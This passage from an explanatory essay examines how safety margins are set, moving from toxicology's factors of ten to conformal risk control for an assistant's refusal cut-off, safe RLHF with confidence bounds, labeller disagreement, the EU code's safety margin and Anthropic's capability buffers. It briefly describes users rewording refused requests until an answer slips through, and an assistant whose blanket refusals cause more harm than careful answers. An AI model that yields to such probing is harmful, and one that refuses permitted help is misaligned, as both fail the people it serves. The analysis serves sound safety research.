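| M | Other considerations, by expert judgement | below 10 |

The earlier example, which went from 50 milligrams per kilogram to 0.5, used only the first two factors. If the rats had received the chemical for 90 days instead of about two years, a toxicologist might divide by another 3, which would lower the limit to 0.17.

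Clausen and Cantwell invented a case to show that such a rule can permit more than the evidence supports. A substance blinds rats, and the highest dose with no observed effect is 4 milligrams per kilogram. With 95% confidence, the rats' true threshold is between 2 and 7.3. Another study finds, also with 95% confidence, that people are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats. Together, these ranges put the human threshold between 0.148 and 33.2 with at least 90% confidence. (Dividing 2 by 13 actually gives 0.154.) The default rule divides 4 by 10 and permits 0.4, which is well inside that range, so the permitted dose might blind people.

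They suggest finding the confidence level at which the statistics would support the rule. If both ranges describe lognormal distributions, the chance that 0.4 is above the human threshold is about 6%, so the data support the rule at 94% confidence. Reducing that chance to 1% would take a factor of about 22. The usual second factor of 10, for sensitive people, would more than cover the difference, but less of it would then be left for them.

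The default factor also stays the same when the data get worse. If people might be anywhere from 0.03 to 100 times as sensitive as rats, the chance that 0.4 is too high rises to about 21%, and the rule still permits 0.4. Regulators tend to use smaller factors as they learn more, but Clausen and Cantwell point out that new knowledge can also justify a larger one, for instance if people prove much more sensitive to the substance than rats.

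One argument for keeping the factors of ten is that they have lasted because they work. Clausen and Cantwell take this argument seriously and compare an old safety factor to a blindfolded walker who looks for the top of a hill by feeling the slope at each step and forgetting the steps before. The walker may end up somewhere high without being able to explain the route. Likewise, a factor that people have adjusted after each accident may be a good one even if nobody remembers the reasons. The factor of 1.5 for aircraft probably has a history of this sort. But this method depends on noticing failures, just as the walker depends on feeling the slope. If the harm from bad advice mostly goes unseen, a company can adjust its margin for years without getting any closer to the right one.

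The company also can't simply borrow toxicology's safety factors. Its doctors judged that the assistant could help healthy adults with fasts of up to two days. Dividing that by 10 gives a limit of under five hours, which is less than most people go without food every night.

### A cut-off from labelled examples

A company with no record of injuries can still collect examples and ask people to label them. The method in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) turns such labels into a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. It applies to any model that has a setting λ for how cautious it is, as long as a more cautious setting never increases the loss.

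Suppose the company has its assistant answer 999 past health questions and asks labellers which answers break the norm. A classifier scores each answer for risk, and the assistant will withhold any answer that scores above a cut-off. An answer that breaks the norm counts as a violation only if the assistant would not have withheld it. The company wants no more than 2% of requests to end in a violation.

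The method picks the least cautious setting for which

n/(n+1) · R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

where n is the number of examples, R(λ) the average loss on them, B the largest loss a single case can cause, and α the limit. When a violation counts as 1 and anything else as 0, this becomes

(observed violations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

| Labelled examples | Violations allowed at a 2% limit | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
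| 49 | 0 | 0% |
| 99 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 499 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 999 | 19 | 1.9% |
| 9,999 | 199 | 1.99% |

With fewer than 49 examples, even a clean record isn't enough, so the method uses its most cautious setting. The margin is the gap between the observed rate and 2%, and it shrinks as examples accumulate.

The extra 1 stands for the next request, which nobody has labelled yet. If the company knew how that request would turn out, it could choose the cut-off from all 1,000 requests so that their average loss was at most 2%. If the requests came in random order, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss would also be at most 2%. The company doesn't know the outcome, so it assumes the worst and counts the new request as a violation. That can only make the cut-off more cautious, which can't increase the loss.

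The guarantee is therefore an average. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the average runs over the labelled examples as well as the new case. A company draws only one set of examples, which may be unlucky. If well over 2% of the unfiltered answers break the norm, a cut-off based on 99 examples has a 41% chance of letting through more than 2%, and a 9% chance of letting through more than 4%. With 999 examples, the chance of exceeding 4% is well under one in a thousand.

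When its assumptions hold, the method keeps the average error within the chosen limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 labelled images and a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the program missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. In many cases the theory also guarantees that the average error is not far below the limit, so the cut-off is not much more cautious than it needs to be.

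The main assumption is that future cases resemble past ones, or more exactly that the order of all the cases, past and future, carries no information. Suppose 5% of the people in the labelled examples take insulin, and at the chosen cut-off the assistant gives bad advice to 21% of them and to 1% of everyone else. The overall rate of bad advice is 2%. If a newspaper then recommends the assistant to people with diabetes, and the share of users who take insulin rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to 5% even though the assistant hasn't changed.

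Even before the newspaper article, the overall rate was 2%, but the rate for the people in most danger was 21%. Toxicologists use a separate factor for sensitive people, and the basic conformal method has no equivalent. The company could add something similar by setting a separate cut-off for people who take insulin, but it would need at least 49 labelled examples from that group alone to enforce a 2% limit.

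### When withholding an answer does harm

So far, a withheld answer has counted as no loss. Once the loss includes harm caused by withholding an answer, a stricter cut-off can increase it, and the proof fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for some losses that rise and fall as the cut-off tightens, the method's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the user has set.

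They offer a repair, which is to charge each case with the worst loss it would suffer at the chosen setting or any stricter one. The adjusted loss can never rise with caution, so the guarantee returns. This works well if the loss is nearly monotone, but it can't help much with fasting. In the earlier invented example, refusing to discuss fasting led to 12 hospital stays per 1,000 people and careful answers to 8. Careful answers would meet a limit of 10 per 1,000. But refusing everyone is a stricter setting, so the repair charges careful answers with at least 12, and no setting passes. The procedure would then fall back on the strictest setting, refusing everyone, which is the more dangerous choice. (The theorem rules this case out by requiring that the strictest setting be acceptable for every person.)

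*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a variant that adjusts the average loss instead of each person's. The variant's curve is lower but omits the correction for sample size, and in the fasting example it would still never go below 12.

A more promising approach is to drop the requirement of monotonicity. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that monotonicity makes the procedure stable, and the second shows that stability gives the guarantee. Roughly, a procedure is stable if a cut-off chosen without seeing a case does about as well on that case as one chosen with it. A company that can establish stability another way can therefore count hospital stays from bad answers and from refusals together. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) faces the same problem in controlling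 how cautiously a system chooses its actions, because the expected loss may not fall as the system becomes more cautious.

### A harm limit with an allowance for error

The same statistical idea can be used in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adapts the usual way of training a language model on human preferences by learning two scores instead of one. The reward score measures how helpful an answer is, and the cost score measures how harmful it is. The model is trained to maximise reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

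An average measured on a sample may be too low by luck, so the researchers tighten the limit during training. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation has to stay below it. They make this allowance larger than ordinary statistics would require, because a model that has been adjusted again and again to do well on some data looks better on those data than it will elsewhere. Afterwards the model takes a safety test on prompts held back from training. It passes if

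average cost + t · s/√m ≤ 0

where m is the number of test prompts, s the standard deviation of the cost, and t a number that depends on the confidence required, about 1.65 for 95%. If the model fails, the procedure returns the message "No Solution Found".

Suppose a model has an average cost of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 2. With 400 test prompts, the allowance is 0.165, so the total is +0.065 and the model fails. With 1,600 prompts, the allowance is 0.082, so the total is −0.018 and the same model passes. More data reduces the margin without making anyone less safe, just as a better sensor does on a robot.

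Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and report that the method produces safe models with high probability and can improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. In the proof, "safe" means only that the average cost score is within the limit. Ninety-nine mild answers at −0.5 and one appalling answer at +40 average −0.095, so a model could satisfy the limit while giving one user in a hundred terrible advice.

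The limit itself is also less solid than the statistics around it. The cost score comes from pairs of answers for which a labeller has said which is more harmful. If C₁ and C₂ are the scores of two answers, the model of human judgement is

P(labeller calls the first more harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C₁ − C₂))

The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave them unchanged but turn an average cost of −0.10 into 4.90. The comparisons can show which answers are worse, but not where zero is, the point above which answers are supposed to count as harmful. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, included extra terms meant to anchor the scale by pushing the scores of harmful answers up and those of harmless ones down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out. Their procedure can establish with 95% confidence that a model is on the right side of a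 threshold, but someone else has to set that threshold.

### Labellers who disagree

Both methods treat the labels as facts, but labellers often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the people who compared answers for an early OpenAI assistant agreed about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its hired labellers. Random choices would agree half the time. Both figures are for choosing the better of two answers, so they don't measure how often people disagree about whether one answer breaks a norm.

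This example uses invented figures to show how disagreement among labellers affects a cut-off. Three labellers judge each of the 999 health answers, and at one cut-off they vote as follows.

| An answer counts as a violation if | Violations | Within the limit of 19? |
|---|---|---|
| all three labellers say so | 12 | yes |
| at least two say so | 19 | yes, just |
| at least one says so | 49 | no |

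The conformal margin for statistical error is a single violation, 19 instead of 20. The choice of how to count the votes changes the total by 37, and no theorem covers it. The bar owner makes the same choice when deciding whether to respect every admissible sharpening or only most of them.

A larger panel of labellers would average out the mistakes of people who misread the question or hurry. But when careful people have read everything and still disagree, the disagreement comes from vagueness in the norm, and a panel of 300 would only measure that vagueness more precisely.

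The cost score of Chittepu and colleagues doesn't distinguish between labellers who disagree and labellers who have no preference. Two answers get the same score if half the labellers are certain that the first is more harmful and half are certain that the second is. They also get the same score if every labeller finds them equally harmful and picks one at random. A company might want a wide margin for answers that divide people so sharply, but it would have to keep the individual votes to identify them.

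### Norms that change and people who look for the edge

Unlike a beam's breaking load, the line for harmful advice moves when opinions or medical knowledge change, and when a company rewrites its own rules, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026. Examples labelled under the old rules can't set a cut-off for the new ones until they are relabelled. The company can at least anticipate this, because it decides when to change the rules.

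The margin gives less protection against people who deliberately look for the edge of a rule. Someone the assistant has refused can reword the question and try again, whereas the wind load on a building doesn't depend on which beam is weakest. At a violation rate of 2%, a person who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. Their requests also depend on where the cut-off is, which violates the assumption behind the guarantee.

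Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to changing conditions and to adversaries, though the user must specify in advance how conditions may change or what an adversary may do. A margin can cover the kinds of attack that the company has already tried on its own system. For other kinds, the company needs different protection, such as noticing when one person makes 50 similar requests.

### The European code's margin

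Where data are lacking, people set margins by judgement. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to do this to meet the safety margin requirement in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account to that date of how the EU expects developers of the most advanced models to test and secure them. The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards.

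The code gives no size for the margin and no method for finding one, but it does require companies to define risk tiers that provide a boundary from which to measure it. The tiers must be measurable and normally have to be defined in terms of what a model can do. At least one must lie beyond what the model has reached.

A company may rate a risk with a word such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a probability, which gives a weaker scale for setting a margin. The smallest possible margin is then one step, from one word to the next, and nobody can say whether the step from "moderate" is larger than the uncertainty in the tests.

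Before a company puts a model on the market, it must also send the EU's AI Office a report detailing its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This could matter more than the definition, because a regulator can compare reports and may find that one company allows for a large jump in capability after testing while another allows for almost none. The UK's drone regulator does much the same with ground risk buffers, but it can refer operators to guidelines.

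The argument for leaving out a number is that the drafters had nothing to base it on. A factor of 2, for example, would have looked like an engineering standard without the test data to support it. But "appropriate" is itself vague, so a company checking whether its margin is large enough faces the same kind of question the margin was supposed to settle.

### Buffers before capability thresholds

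One AI company once set its margin as a number. In a published policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels by how much catastrophic harm they could help cause, and promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the protections in place. Its tests were meant to have a 6× buffer, so that a model that just triggered a warning would still need six times as much *effective compute* to reach the dangerous ability. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

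Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase, so a model could narrowly pass one test and grow by a factor of 4 before the next. That left a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for everything else that might go wrong. Aircraft designers use the same factor, but Anthropic had no equivalent of their flight records.

The buffer also covered mistakes in testing. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the old policy on what would happen if a model already in use turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers but, "given the safety buffer", expected that it would rarely have to withdraw it from existing ones. The post describes the replacement as slightly worse.

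Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) explains in its change log that the science of testing is "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". The 2024 version instead set a vague norm, asking for a case that models were "sufficiently far" from the thresholds, together with informal estimates of how further progress would affect them.

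The main text of the policy's current version has no buffer. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and says that Anthropic cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed one. For the threshold at which AI does most AI research, the policy says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. These would act as a buffer, but the policy doesn't define any.

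That threshold is defined partly in numbers. It covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, and also a doubling in the rate of AI progress that Anthropic observes or expects, if the automation of research is a plausible cause. If effective compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, a doubled rate would mean 81-fold growth. Anthropic admits that the definition has been hard to put into practice, and revised it in both April and July 2026. Such frequent changes would make it difficult to keep a fixed distance from the threshold.

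The commitment behind the thresholds has also changed. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't follow the recommendations alone, because if a careful developer paused, careless ones might simply continue without it. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that on balance honesty about such constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also reports that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023.

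*Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggested setting the threshold for Anthropic's third safety level at a hundredth of the risk that marks the fourth. If the fourth level began at a yearly risk of 0.01% before any safeguards, the third would begin at 0.0001%. Toxicologists also use a factor of 100, made up of two factors of ten, but they apply it to a dose measured in rats, while this proposal applies it to the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

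Anthropic had a good reason to drop the 6× buffer. If nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes with six times the effective compute, the number is falsely precise. But even a rough number lets outsiders tell when a company has broken its limit, which a strong argument does not. The bar owner's limit of 47 decibels was partly arbitrary too, and it still kept the music from getting a decibel louder every weekend. A company that releases a slightly more capable model every few months risks the same drift, since each model may seem "sufficiently far" from the threshold if the last one did.

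Companies could also start to build the record they lack. The European code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties they should consider. Before testing a new model, a company could write down how capable it expects the model to be, then record afterwards how far off its prediction was. Anthropic says the risk reports it now publishes every three to six months quantify risk, so some of the material may already exist.

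Conformal reasoning would turn such a record into a margin. If the company has made 19 forecasts and uses its worst underestimate as the buffer, the chance that the next underestimate is larger is 1 in 20, provided the errors come in no particular order. At three forecasts a year, collecting 19 takes more than six years. The company could collect them faster by forecasting dozens of test results for each model, but the errors for one model would probably be related. If progress speeds up, the newest errors would tend to be the largest, and a buffer based on the old ones would be too small.
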